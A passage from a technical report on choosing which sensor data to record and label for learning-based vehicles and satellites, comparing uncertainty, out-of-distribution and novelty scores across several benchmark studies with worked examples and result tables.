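On-board recording is especially constrained on a small satellite, which has little storage and narrow windows for sending data to the ground, and experts must label whatever arrives. *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications* (Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark for this problem. Its model estimates a satellite's position and orientation from a camera image. The researchers trained the model on 300 simulated images with empty space in the background, then gave it 100 batches of 20 images. Some of these had the Earth in the background or a lens flare, and a growing share of pixels, up to 10%, was faulty.

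After each batch, a selection method picked images to label, and the model retrained on them before the next batch. The researchers compared random choice, choosing the images with the highest uncertainty, and a method that selected for both uncertainty and variety. They limited each method to between 5% and 75% of the images.

Their uncertainty score needs just one network. Before the mission, software works out which combinations of the network's weights the training data determine precisely and which they constrain only weakly. For each new image, it then estimates how much the output would change if the weakly constrained combinations shifted a little. A large change means that the training data don't determine the answer well, so the score measures a lack of data. Scoring an image takes one ordinary run of the network and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find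 how each weight affects the output.

Choosing the most uncertain images beat random choice on average at the same budget, but it can select too many similar images. If a batch holds several lens flares and several Earth backgrounds, the highest scores may all belong to lens flares, and the model learns nothing about Earth backgrounds. The third method avoids this by checking whether two images depend on the same uncertain weights. It picks a set whose combined effect on the model is close to that of labelling the whole batch.

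With this method, the model performed about as well as one trained on every image, with only half of the images labelled. When the limit on labelling was set between 40% and 75% of the images, the method never labelled more than 60%, whereas the other two methods always reached the limit.

Labelling half of the images still means labelling about 1,000, over three times the original training set, and a trigger that saved half of a car's windows would be of little use. Unfamiliar images were also common in the benchmark, so selecting a familiar one by mistake did little harm. No method, including labelling every image, noticeably improved the model on batches where the satellite had only empty space behind it. The benchmark is therefore evidence that uncertainty can help choose among clips that are already likely to be unusual, but it is weaker evidence that uncertainty can find one unusual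 window in 10,000.

The selection by batch suggests a practical alternative to a fixed threshold. A car could keep the few most uncertain windows of each drive. This would cap its uploads even if a fault raised all the scores, but it would also save ordinary windows from every uneventful trip.

### Selecting clips for an end-to-end driving model

Uncertainty has done much worse on recorded driving. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that chooses a path directly from sensor data, out of 16,384 candidates. They started with a small training set, added ten-second clips chosen from a larger pool by different methods, then retrained and tested the model. The test score, out of 100, combines nine measures, including progress, lane keeping and avoiding collisions.

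Besides random choice, they compared four methods:

- Uncertainty took the clips with the highest entropy over the candidate paths, averaged over the clip's frames.
- Coreset repeatedly added the clip that differed most, in the model's internal features, from everything already chosen.
- Chameleon used those features to decide how many clips to draw from each of four cities.
- MOSAIC, the researchers' own method, ran short trial trainings to estimate how much each city's clips would help, then drew the next clip from whichever city promised the largest gain.

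The two pools were Navtrain, a selection of 4,141 clips from which its makers had removed trivial driving, and OpenScene, a broader pool of 31,539 clips. With no added clips, the model scored 83.97 on the first setting and 72.0 on the second.

| Pool | Clips added | Random | Uncertainty | Coreset | Chameleon | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navtrain | 100 | 84.66 | 84.50 | 85.29 | 84.57 | 86.29 |
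| Navtrain | 200 | 85.45 | 84.84 | 86.12 | 86.04 | 87.04 |
| Navtrain | 400 | 86.69 | 86.07 | 87.09 | 87.04 | 88.21 |
| Navtrain | 800 | 87.41 | 86.69 | 88.48 | 88.33 | 89.10 |
| Navtrain | 1,600 | 88.62 | 87.75 | 89.30 | 89.50 | 90.18 |
| Navtrain | 2,400 | 89.42 | 88.95 | 89.75 | 90.05 | 90.31 |
| OpenScene | 250 | 72.84 | 70.78 | 76.26 | 72.97 | 77.38 |
| OpenScene | 500 | 74.19 | 69.77 | 78.12 | 75.98 | 79.38 |
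| OpenScene | 1,000 | 75.84 | 71.12 | 80.46 | 79.08 | 81.68 |
| OpenScene | 2,000 | 78.39 | 69.94 | 81.37 | 81.35 | 82.78 |
| OpenScene | 4,000 | 80.38 | 73.46 | 83.63 | 82.92 | 84.25 |
| OpenScene | 8,000 | 82.32 | 75.63 | 84.49 | 84.43 | 85.02 |

With 100 added Navtrain clips, selecting by uncertainty came close to random selection, and the gap of 0.16 was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. At all other budgets it did worse than random selection, though sometimes only slightly. On OpenScene, adding 8,000 uncertain clips left the model slightly below its score with 1,000 random clips. With up to 2,000 uncertain clips, it scored lower than with no added clips.

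Two explanations seem likely, though the experiment doesn't test them. The score is the entropy of one model's output, which can't separate noise from lack of data, so it probably favoured scenes with many reasonable paths. Taking the top clips from a single ranking also tends to collect near-copies of the same scene, as Banerjee and colleagues found with lens flares. Coreset selects for variety and beat random choice at every budget, which fits the second explanation. Curation may have limited the harm on Navtrain, where even the badly chosen clips showed demanding traffic.

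These results don't count against ensembles, which the researchers didn't try, and the aim was a better driving score, which isn't the same as finding novel conditions. They are still a warning about the trigger that needs the least extra computation, which saves windows based on the entropy of probabilities the car already computes. A team that used it could end up with a worse training set than it would get by saving windows at random.

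MOSAIC did best at every budget, partly because it ranked clips by how well the model had driven on them. A version that didn't use the cities and simply added the clips with the lowest driving scores did about as well as the full method up to about 800 clips. But scoring the driving requires labels for the objects around the car, which don't exist when an on-board trigger has to decide. The researchers looked for signals that were easier to compute, such as the gap between the model's path and the recorded driver's, but none ranked the clips in nearly the same order as the driving scores. Coreset needs no labels, only features that the driving model computes anyway and a record of the clips already chosen, so it is easier to adapt for use on board.

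## Out-of-distribution scores: a test that detected the dataset instead of the novelty

Software usually computes an out-of-distribution (OOD) score from a feature vector, a list of numbers that a neural network produces for each image or clip. Similar scenes tend to get similar vectors, so the distance between two vectors can indicate how different the scenes are. Coreset used these distances to pick varied clips in the driving-model test. An OOD trigger uses them to save any window whose vector is too far from those of the model's training data.

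### Three scores, worked through in two dimensions

The most direct score is the distance from the new window's vector *z* to its *k*-th nearest training vector:

nearest-neighbour score = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

The bars mean straight-line distance. With *k* above 1, a single odd training example can't make everything near it look familiar.

The Mahalanobis score replaces the individual training examples with a summary, their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The matrix records how widely the vectors spread in each direction:

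Mahalanobis score = √((*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ))

If two features *x* and *y* vary independently, with means μₓ and μᵧ and standard deviations *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ, the Mahalanobis distance becomes √((*x* − μₓ)²/*s*ₓ² + (*y* − μᵧ)²/*s*ᵧ²), the distance from the mean measured in standard deviations. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) also describes a version for classifiers that fits one mean per class and uses the distance to the closest mean.

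The third kind of score is the reconstruction error, which SelfOracle used. If *z* is the input and *ẑ* the network's copy,

reconstruction error = ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖

A close relative hides part of the input, predicts the feature vector of the whole, and measures the angle between the predicted vector *p* and the actual vector *t*:

prediction error = 1 − (*p* · *t*) / (‖*p*‖ ‖*t*‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle, so a prediction in the right direction scores 0.

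For example, suppose the training set has four windows, two recorded by day with the vectors (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and two by night with (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (0, 0) and the standard deviations are 3 and 1, so the Mahalanobis score of a window (*x*, *y*) is √(*x*²/9 + *y*²). For the reconstruction error, suppose the network can pass on only one of the two numbers. The training error is lowest when it keeps *x*, which varies more, and replaces *y* with its average, 0. The reconstruction error of a window is then |*y*|.

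| New window | Vector | Nearest neighbour (*k* = 1) | Mahalanobis | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | (3, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Dusk | (0, 0) | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unusually dark night | (6, 1) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Night with a strange object | (3, 4) | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4 |

The dusk window is far from every training example but sits exactly on the mean, so the Mahalanobis score rates it the most typical window. The last two windows are equally far from their nearest neighbours, but the Mahalanobis score ranks the strange object higher because the training data hardly vary in the direction where it differs. The prediction error behaves similarly here. If the network predicts (3, 0) and the actual vector is (3, 4), the cosine is 9/15 and the error is 0.4, but if the actual vector is (3, 1), the error is only about 0.05.

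The Mahalanobis score works best when the training vectors form a single bell-shaped cloud, or one per class. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested an image classifier's vectors and found that they did not form such clouds. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) attributes much of this to the vectors' lengths, which vary in ways inconsistent with a bell-shaped distribution. Sun and colleagues rescale every vector to length 1 before measuring distances.

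The nearest-neighbour score takes more memory. A million training vectors of 1,024 four-byte numbers fill about 4 gigabytes, while a mean and covariance matrix of the same width need about 4 megabytes. A car could store only a sample of the training vectors, but some familiar scenes would then look far from the training data.

Sun and colleagues set their limit so that 95% of familiar images passed. On small photographs, with unfamiliar images from five other datasets, the nearest-neighbour score let through 29% of the unfamiliar images and the Mahalanobis score 38%. In this report's terms, the nearest-neighbour score had a capture rate of 71% at a false-trigger rate of 5%. At those rates, the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars would save about 26 of its 36 novel windows a day along with 18,000 ordinary ones, a yield of 0.14%.

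The results also depended on where the unfamiliar images came from. After the researchers trained the classifier to place images of the same class close together, the nearest-neighbour score missed 11% of the images from the five other datasets. It missed 39% of the images from CIFAR-100, a companion to the training dataset that contains different kinds of object.

### Average precision and AUC

Researchers usually judge these scores by how well they rank clips, which avoids having to choose a limit. Suppose a score ranks five clips in the order unusual, ordinary, ordinary, unusual, ordinary.

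Average precision (AP) is the average of the yields at each unusual clip in the list, where the yield is the unusual share of the clips up to that point. Here the yield is one of one at the first clip and two of four at the fourth, so AP = (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. A random order scores roughly the share of unusual clips in the set, which is 0.50 in a half-and-half test but about 0.0001 in a fleet where one window in 10,000 is novel.

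AUC is the area under the curve that plots the capture rate against the false-trigger rate for every possible limit. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unusual clip scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The five clips form six pairs of one unusual and one ordinary clip. The first unusual clip scores higher than all three ordinary clips and the second scores higher than one, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 however rare the unusual clips are, so a score can have a high AUC and still produce a tiny yield.

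### What "Asleep at the Wheel" tested

Pavuluri and colleagues published their test of a prediction-error score in August 2026. They wanted to rank unlabelled clips so that reviewers would see reckless driving, unexpected manoeuvres and broken traffic rules first.

They started with V-JEPA 2, a video network from Meta that turns a clip into 1,024 numbers, and kept its weights frozen, meaning that no further training changed them. They then built the score in four steps:

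1. Split each clip into pairs of consecutive frames and blank out half of the small square patches in each pair.
2. Run the blanked and the complete version through the frozen network to get two feature vectors.
3. Train a small second network, the predictor, to work out the complete version's vector from the blanked version's. It trained only on unlabelled clips from nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore.
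4. Score a new clip by the prediction error given above, averaged over its frame pairs.

The reasoning was that a predictor trained on ordinary traffic would be bad at filling in the missing parts of an unusual scene.

The first benchmark had 64 clips, half of them worth reviewing. Of those 32, 13 came from Waymo's public dataset, 9 from BDD100K, and 10 from nuScenes. All 32 routine clips came from nuScenes. The score reached an average precision of 0.89, against 0.50 for chance.

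All 83 clips in the second benchmark came from nuScenes, and 20 of them were worth reviewing. The same trained predictor scored 0.29, compared with 0.24 for chance.

The score had mostly been measuring which dataset a clip came from. It averaged 0.103 on Waymo and BDD100K clips and 0.027 on nuScenes clips, and it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.965. The datasets differ in cameras, resolution and colour processing, and a simple classifier trained on the frozen vectors identified the source with an AUC of 1.00. When the researchers removed the predictor and measured only how far blanking patches moved the vector, the AUC fell to 0.45. Training on nuScenes had therefore made the score sensitive to the source.

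A score that ranked the 22 outside clips first and left the nuScenes clips in random order would have an expected AP of about 0.90 on the first benchmark. The predictor achieved almost exactly that, which supports this reading.

### The classifier that learned from labels

The low score on the second benchmark could mean that the frozen vectors contain no information about which clips are worth reviewing. To check, Pavuluri and colleagues had two people label 437 nuScenes clips from other scenes and trained a simple classifier on the same vectors. They also tried a nearest-neighbour score. The table gives the results on the 83 clips.

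| Method | AP | AUC | Clips worth reviewing in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 0.24 | 0.50 | 2.4 |
| Prediction error | 0.29 | 0.53 | 3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.30 | 0.63 | 2 |
| Classifier trained on labels | 0.50 | 0.66 | 6 |

The classifier put twice as many useful clips in the top ten as the prediction error did, so the vectors do hold some of the information needed to find them. The researchers think the predictor didn't use it because learning the general look of nuScenes reduces its average error far more than learning about rare events. Averaging the vectors over each clip probably hurt too, since something that fills a few patches for one second barely changes the average.

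More training data and other clip lengths didn't help. With five times the data, the prediction error reached an AP of 0.28, while that of an untrained predictor reached 0.30.

The classifier's lead over the other scores is less certain than the two AP figures suggest. With only 20 useful clips, moving a few of them up or down the list changes the AP a good deal, and by AUC the classifier barely beat the nearest-neighbour score. On the 437 labelled clips, where chance was 0.21, the prediction error reached 0.32, nearest neighbours 0.33, and the classifier 0.41 when tested on scenes it hadn't trained on. The scores that didn't use labels therefore seem to have carried a weak signal.

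The study covers one encoder, one way of hiding patches and one target. The target matters because a clip worth reviewing isn't always novel. If drivers in nuScenes often cut each other off, a score trained on nuScenes should rate that as familiar, but the benchmark still counts it as a failure. The study also ranked stored clips offline, where someone can always review the top ten. An on-board trigger needs a threshold set in advance, and the study reports no false-trigger rate for any threshold.

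Computing power was sufficient. One data-centre graphics card from 2017 scored four to five clips a second with about 2 gigabytes of memory, and a recorder needs only one score every ten seconds.

### The same fault in other tests

A test that takes its unusual examples from one source and its ordinary ones from another can end up detecting the source instead of the novelty. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a road-damage detector with clean roads from one dataset and cracked roads from another. Its AUC was about 1.0, which they attribute to differences in cameras and locations, and it also raised false alarms on lane markings.

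More controlled tests on image classifiers show the same sensitivity. Researchers distinguish a semantic shift, in which new kinds of object appear, from a covariate shift, in which the objects are familiar but the lighting, style or camera has changed. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports that detectors can't flag a large share of semantic shifts without also flagging a large share of covariate shifts. In one example, a photograph ranked as more familiar than 99% of the images of new objects on three different scores. After a modest change in its appearance, it ranked as more familiar than only 61% to 84% of them, depending on the score, although the classifier still named the object correctly.

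### What this means in a car

Suppose a fleet sets its limit on ordinary windows from one camera model, and ten of its 1,000 cars then get a new camera. If the new images shift the score as much as Waymo's and BDD100K's did, nearly every window from those ten cars will exceed the limit. With each car driving one hour a day, the ten would save about 3,600 clips daily, as many as the whole fleet would save at a false-trigger rate of 1%. Moving to another city or updating the camera's colour settings could have the same effect. The extra recordings would continue until somebody refits the score, whereas those caused by a smeared lens stop once it is cleaned.

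The opposite error, missing a new event in a familiar scene, is harder to notice. If a child runs out between parked cars at noon, on a street the fleet drives every day, almost everything in the usual camera's image is familiar, so the average feature vector hardly changes and the buffer overwrites the clip. The score can miss model errors in the same way. In *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll (2025) compared two models trained for the same task by different methods and found failures "most often in seemingly normal situations".

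A team can check for the first problem before deployment by measuring how well the score separates ordinary windows from two camera models or two cities. An AUC near 0.5 is good, and one near 0.965 means the trigger will mostly detect the hardware. Pavuluri and colleagues recommend taking both unusual and ordinary test clips from every source, and training a supervised classifier on the same features to see how much a better score could detect.

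The simplest repair is to use a separate reference set and limit for each camera model, though fitting a strict limit takes hundreds of hours of ordinary driving. *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (2025), a study of machine sounds, deals with the case where only a few reference recordings from the new conditions exist. It rescales each score by the density of nearby reference examples, so that a distance that is normal in a sparse region no longer counts as large. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) combines a score from features that reflect both content and style with one from simple image statistics that reflect only style, so that the style cancels out. Some recorders instead update the reference on board during driving.

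### When the new camera is the novelty

Cancelling out style is a mistake if developers need to record it. For a model trained in daylight, a night drive is as novel as an overturned lorry. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) argues for detecting changed appearance, because a system may perform worse at night even when every object on the road is familiar. Yang and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model should cope with changed appearance. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, treat both new objects and changed appearance as worth flagging. They report that rejecting the flagged images improved the results of networks that label every pixel of a road scene.

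*Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation* (Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues, 2022) gave the strongest evidence for the appearance view. The researchers trained a network to tell each of BDD100K's clear daytime driving images apart from all the others, which needs no labels. The network turned each image into a vector of length 1, and the researchers fitted a bell-like distribution around the vectors' average direction. Because the distribution has a single centre, the score depends only on the angle between a new image's vector and that direction, and it has the same blind spot for in-between scenes as the Mahalanobis score in the example.

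They tested the score on images from conditions left out of training and compared it with an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The table gives the AUCs.

| Condition left out of training | Novelty score | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Dusk or dawn | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Night | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Pedestrians | 0.73 | not tested |

All of these images came from one collection, so a detector couldn't pick out the unusual ones by recognizing which dataset they came from. Some labels were wrong or debatable, which lowered the figures. For example, some dry scenes were marked as rain.

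The AUCs are still too low for a trigger that has to find rare windows. If the scores of day and night images followed bell curves of the same width, then at an AUC of 0.80, a threshold with a 0.01% false-trigger rate would catch only about 0.6% of the night images.

The pedestrian test comes closest to measuring whether the score can detect new content. Ranjbar and colleagues removed every image with a pedestrian from the training set, then tested on images with and without them. The AUC was 0.73, and it rose to 0.79 when the input included several frames and the driver's actions. Even here, the score may have responded partly to the surroundings, because images with pedestrians probably show more city streets than the rest.

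The researchers then checked whether the novelty score predicted errors. They trained a separate network on 729 clear daytime images to label every pixel as road, car, building and so on, then plotted its error on daytime and nighttime test images against the score. Error generally rose with novelty, with a fair amount of scatter.

This result doesn't contradict *Asleep at the Wheel*. A network trained only on daytime images does worse at night because the images look different, and a score that measures this difference will predict the drop in performance. The score won't necessarily predict which of two noon drives contains a near-collision. The studies also had different goals, since Ranjbar and colleagues wanted to know when to distrust a network and Pavuluri and colleagues wanted clips worth a reviewer's time.

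Even in a search for changed appearance, many of the images the score picks out are of little use. Ranjbar and colleagues trained on the full BDD100K collection and show twelve of the images their method ranked as least typical. Three show road works, a crane or a rare road sign. Six have faults such as blur, wrong colours, a crooked camera or something blocking the view. In two the road is hardly visible, and in the last the clouds have an unusual shape.

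Recordings of a new appearance quickly become less useful to a fleet. The first hundred windows from a new camera help show whether the model still works, but the next hundred thousand add very little. Developers also know when they are about to change a camera or start operating in a new city, so they can schedule the recording without a trigger.

### Scoring the drive instead of the image

A score based on the car's movements and the positions of other road users can avoid most of the camera's influence. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (Le, Manhardt and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 100 hours of driving on public roads in Europe. The team cut the recordings into six-second windows and described each by a few features, including relative change in speed, lane keeping, collision risk, rain, glare and road condition.

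They scored the windows with an isolation forest, which splits the data again and again at random until each window stands alone. An unusual window takes fewer splits to separate, so the score is

score = 2^(−*h*/*c*)

where *h* is the average number of splits the window took and *c* is the number expected for a data sample of that size. A window that takes the expected number scores 0.5, and one that takes a quarter of it scores 0.84. In the version they favoured, 50 networks with random weights first transform the features, which makes it easier to isolate unusual combinations.

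Of the 100 highest-scoring windows, 84 matched the researchers' list of rare or risky situations, compared with 65 for a plain isolation forest and 12 for 100 random windows. Hand-written rules had produced the list from the same features the forest used, flagging conditions such as a very large change in speed or poor lane keeping in heavy rain. The 84 matches therefore show that the forest agreed with the rules, but they are little evidence of how well it detects unusual events that no rule covers. The random result is also odd, because the list held only about 2% of the windows, so 100 random windows should have matched about two.

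Le and colleagues also watched video from the highest-scoring windows and found real hazards, including a car that braked suddenly when the vehicle in front changed lanes without signalling. An image score tends to miss events like this, which happen in familiar surroundings. But the features can't describe anything the car's detectors don't report, so a flock of birds would register only if the car slowed for it.

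A trigger can also score the paths of nearby vehicles. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) measures how much training on a newly observed path would change the last layer of a network that predicts movement. In one simulated drive, the score peaked four time steps before a collision. On Argoverse, a collection of real traffic data, unusual paths often scored lower than ordinary ones, so a trigger set to fire on high scores would have missed them. A team using such a score needs some labelled unusual paths from its own roads to find out whether high or low scores should trigger recording.

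## Recorders that weigh what has already been seen

Triggers based on motion limits or frozen OOD scores save the hundredth example of an event as readily as the first. By then the developers probably have all the examples they need, but each new clip still takes up storage, upload capacity and a reviewer's time. To avoid this, software has to keep track of what the car or the fleet has already encountered and use that to decide whether to save the next clip.

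### The Smart Black Box: from rarity to value

Yao and Atkins begin with how often events happen. Ten times a second, their software checks for a cut-in, hard braking, a conflict and a crash. A frame with none of these counts as ordinary, and a frame with several takes the value of the most valuable one. The value comes from the event's probability:

value = −log₂(probability)

Halving an event's frequency therefore adds 1 to its value. The researchers then divide the values by about 13 so that a crash has a value of 1.

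The probabilities are estimates from 10,000 simulated drives on a three-lane highway. The table shows them alongside the average picture quality that the recorder gave each kind of frame in a later test drive.

| Frame | Share of frames | Value | Average quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 0.009 | 0.44 |
| Cut-in within 100 m | 4.5% | 0.34 | 0.76 (all cut-ins) |
| Cut-in within 30 m | 1.0% | 0.53 | |
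| Hard braking | 3.5% | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Conflict | 0.15% | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The value of a cut-in depends on its distance, since one at 80 metres hardly matters and one at 10 metres does. For each cut-in, the software uses the probability of a cut-in at least that close. Cut-ins at unusually long range are also rare, but this formula does not value them more highly for that.

The value then sets how hard the software compresses each frame. A JPEG file grows slowly as quality rises from zero and steeply near the top, so the software raises the quality until the next improvement would cost more storage than it is worth. With the researchers' settings, this works out to roughly

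quality = 1 − 0.083 / value

or zero where the result is negative. The formula gives 0.78 for hard braking and 0.88 for a conflict, close to the averages in the table. An ordinary frame gets zero on its own account. The average for ordinary frames is as high as 0.44 because the software also raises the value of frames just before and after an event, and more than half of the ordinary frames lay within two seconds of one.

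That margin is short. The raised value falls to about a third of the event's value one second away and to almost nothing two seconds away. If the cause of a conflict appeared five seconds earlier, the recorder may keep only poor-quality frames of it.

### Deleting the least valuable buffer

The software groups frames into buffers of 3 to 60 seconds, 7.5 on average. A buffer's score is the highest product of value and quality among its frames. When the on-board store is full, the software deletes buffers, starting with the lowest score, until the new one fits.

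A small ageing factor favours recent buffers by multiplying each new buffer's score by slightly more than the last one's. Yao and Atkins don't give the size of the factor. If it were 0.1% per buffer, a hard-braking clip would outrank a cut-in at 30 metres recorded 450 buffers earlier, which is nearly an hour at the average buffer length. Teams would need to consider the upload schedule when setting the factor, because too large a factor turns the store back into a queue that drops the oldest data first.

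The researchers compared their deletion rule with such a queue, known as first-in-first-out. Both used the same compression, so they differed only in which frames they deleted. The test was one simulated drive of three hours and 12 minutes, which produced 21 gigabytes of images, or 1.8 gigabytes after compression. The table shows how many frames remained at the end.

| Store | Deletion rule | Ordinary | Cut-in | Hard braking | Conflict |
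|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | None | 106,230 | 2,955 | 5,865 | 541 |
| 1,500 MB | Lowest value first | 74,271 | 2,725 | 5,547 | 541 |
| 1,500 MB | Oldest first | 90,953 | 2,530 | 5,036 | 456 |
| 500 MB | Lowest value first | 21,135 | 1,182 | 1,599 | 541 |
| 500 MB | Oldest first | 31,207 | 738 | 1,719 | 113 |

With the small store, deleting by value kept every conflict frame, while deleting by age kept 21% of them. Deleting by value did slightly worse on hard braking, losing 73% of those frames before anyone could have reviewed them, because the simulated cars braked hard so often that these clips ranked below close cut-ins.

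The recorder captured every conflict under assumptions that a real car wouldn't meet. The simulation gave the software the exact position and speed of every nearby car, and Yao and Atkins assumed that it always detected events correctly. On the road, a faulty sensor could report false conflicts all day, and each one would push a real hard-braking clip out of storage.

### What a fixed table of rarities leaves out

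Simulated cars braked beyond 4.4 metres per second squared in 3.5% of frames. Drivers in the 100-Car study triggered its somewhat stricter braking rules about once every four hours. With realistic frequencies, the values and perhaps their order would change, so a team would have to estimate them from its own fleet.

More importantly for the fault described at the start, the table does not change while the car drives. The hundredth hard-braking clip has the same value as the first, apart from the ageing factor. If a commuter meets a conflict at the same motorway junction every morning, the store will slowly fill with conflicts and lose everything ranked below them. Yao and Atkins suggest that future versions should take into account, among other things, how often each event type has been observed.

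Recounting would help only modestly, because the logarithm changes slowly. If hard braking became twice as common, its value would fall from 0.37 to about 0.29. It would have to become nearly nine times as common, at about 30% of frames, for its value to fall to 0.13.

The design also cannot assign value to an event that nobody specified in advance. If a car passes a flock of birds without braking, the frames count as ordinary, so the software compresses them most and deletes them first. Yao and Atkins measured how this compression affects an object detector, treating its output on the uncompressed images as correct. The detector scored 0.80 on conflict frames and 0.47 on ordinary frames. When every frame was stored at medium quality, it scored 0.67 and 0.68 respectively, but the recordings took up a third more storage.

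### A novelty score that updates as the car records

Reis, Ransiek and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Driven Novelty Score for Diverse In-Vehicle Data Recording*, work from the look of objects instead of a list of events. They call their method dynamic mean shift. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, but the mean and covariance describe what the car has saved so far:

1. The software crops each object of interest out of the camera image and resizes the crop to 64 by 64 pixels.
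2. EfficientNet-B4, an image network trained beforehand, turns the crop into a vector *z* of 2,560 numbers.
3. The software computes the score, which is the squared Mahalanobis distance of *z* from the running mean μ, using the running covariance Σ.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the car saves the image. Otherwise it discards it.
5. After saving, the software adds *z* to the statistics, so that similar objects will score lower from then on.

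The last step does not need the old images. If the car has saved *N* objects and adds one more, making *M* = *N* + 1, then

new μ = (*N* × old μ + *z*) / *M*

new Σ = (*A* − *M* μ μᵀ) / (*M* − 1)

where μ in the second line is the new mean and *A* is a running total of *z* *z*ᵀ over all saved objects. The researchers blend Σ with a matrix that has the same spread in every direction, which keeps the distance usable while the car has saved only a few objects.

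Suppose the score uses one feature, the saved objects have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, and the threshold is 5. An object with the value 10 scores (10 − 2)² / 4 = 16, so the car saves it. How much this changes the score of the next identical object depends on how many objects the car had already saved.

| Objects already saved | Score at first sighting | Score at second sighting |
|---|---|---|
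| 3 | 16 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 15.7 |

A condition needs far fewer sightings to count as familiar early in a collection than later. With three objects saved, one sighting is enough to make the next look ordinary, but with 1,000 saved, the score drops below 5 only after about 130 sightings.

### Speed and patch size

Reis and colleagues report that the method can score and update 32 images per second even if every image holds 64 novel objects. Their measured times, 14.3 milliseconds for scoring and 18.3 for updating, work out to about 31 images per second. They used a desktop processor with a gaming graphics card, not a car's computer, but a trigger that decides once per ten-second window could run on far weaker hardware.

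The time doesn't grow as the car saves more, unlike in a nearest-neighbour search, where the reference set keeps growing. But it grows very quickly with crop size. An update took about 79 milliseconds at 128 by 128 pixels and almost nine seconds at 256 by 256. Doubling the width and height of the crop makes the vector four times as long and the covariance matrix 16 times as large. At the largest size, the matrix would have about 1.7 billion entries. Small crops make the method practical but lose detail in large objects.

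Another program has to find the objects first, so the method can't score anything that the detector misses.

### Training on what the filter keeps

The researchers tested the filter on the German Traffic Sign Benchmark, a collection of road sign photographs. They used 8,164 training images and copied the set 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times to imitate increasingly repetitive driving. They shuffled each stream, ran the filter at five thresholds, and trained a small classifier on what remained. For comparison, they trained the same classifier on the whole stream and on random samples the same size as each filtered set.

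In one example run, the filter kept all of the first 78 images and rejected every image after number 52,983. This is the right result because a stream that long must have held at least eight copies of each image, and nearly every distinct image had already appeared by then.

Without copies, discarding 10% of the images raised the classifier's test accuracy from 42% to 44%. Both figures are very low for this benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of how a full-sized network would respond. With eight copies, accuracy held steady or improved even when the filter discarded over 90% of the stream.

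The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because seven of the eight copies in that stream, or 87.5% of it, were repeats. Reis and colleagues found that the best training set was consistently about 80% of the size of the original collection, however many copies the stream contained. With eight copies, that is about 10% of the stream.

The copies also put the random samples at a disadvantage. A random tenth of the eight-copy stream would contain about 6,500 images, only about 4,650 of them different. On average, the random samples gave lower test accuracy that varied more between runs, which the researchers attributed to overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples. A simple check for duplicates might have closed much of the gap. In the stream without copies, the random sample did about as well as the filter at one setting, when both discarded 30%.

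The filter also made the number of images of each kind of sign more even, but mostly at settings too strict to be useful. In the full set, the most common kind had 13.3 times as many images as the rarest. The ratio was still 12.5 after a 78% reduction. It fell to 5.9 after a 99.5% reduction, but if the stream held four copies of the set, that leaves only about 170 images for 42 kinds of sign. The researchers warn that filtering this aggressively makes the classifier's performance collapse.

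None of these tests measured whether the filter finds novel conditions. Every test image showed a kind of sign that appeared in training, so there is no capture rate, false-trigger rate or yield. Because the method uses a single mean, a new kind of object that lies between two familiar kinds can score as typical, like the dusk window in the earlier example. Reis and colleagues plan to extend the method from objects to whole scenes and are looking at statistics with several centres to do so.

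### A similar filter on European roads

Lindberg (2026), in *Novelty-Aware Frame Selection for Streaming Object Detection*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, tested a related filter on images from the Zenseact Open Dataset, recorded on real drives across Europe. Lindberg trained an object detector on 2,000 images of city streets by day, then fed it the remaining images once, in an order that moved through bad weather and darkness to country roads. The filter measured the Mahalanobis distance of each image's features and selected the unusual images for further training.

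Lindberg set the threshold so that the filter would accept 20% of images. When the reference stayed frozen, acceptance drifted up to 77%, as predicted earlier for a fleet that moves to a new city. Acceptance also rose because the detector kept learning during the stream, which changed its features for the same image while the reference stayed the same. Refreshing the detector used for scoring, the reference and the threshold together at regular intervals kept the acceptance rate under control.

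The comparison with random choice is fairer than in the traffic-sign test, because the images weren't copies and each random baseline accepted the same share of images as its paired filter. Lindberg calls the gains in detection "positive but modest". The clearer benefit was that the filter reliably favoured images from unfamiliar conditions. At a 20% acceptance rate, though, the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars would store 72,000 windows a day.

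### Sample-only and dataset-relative triggers

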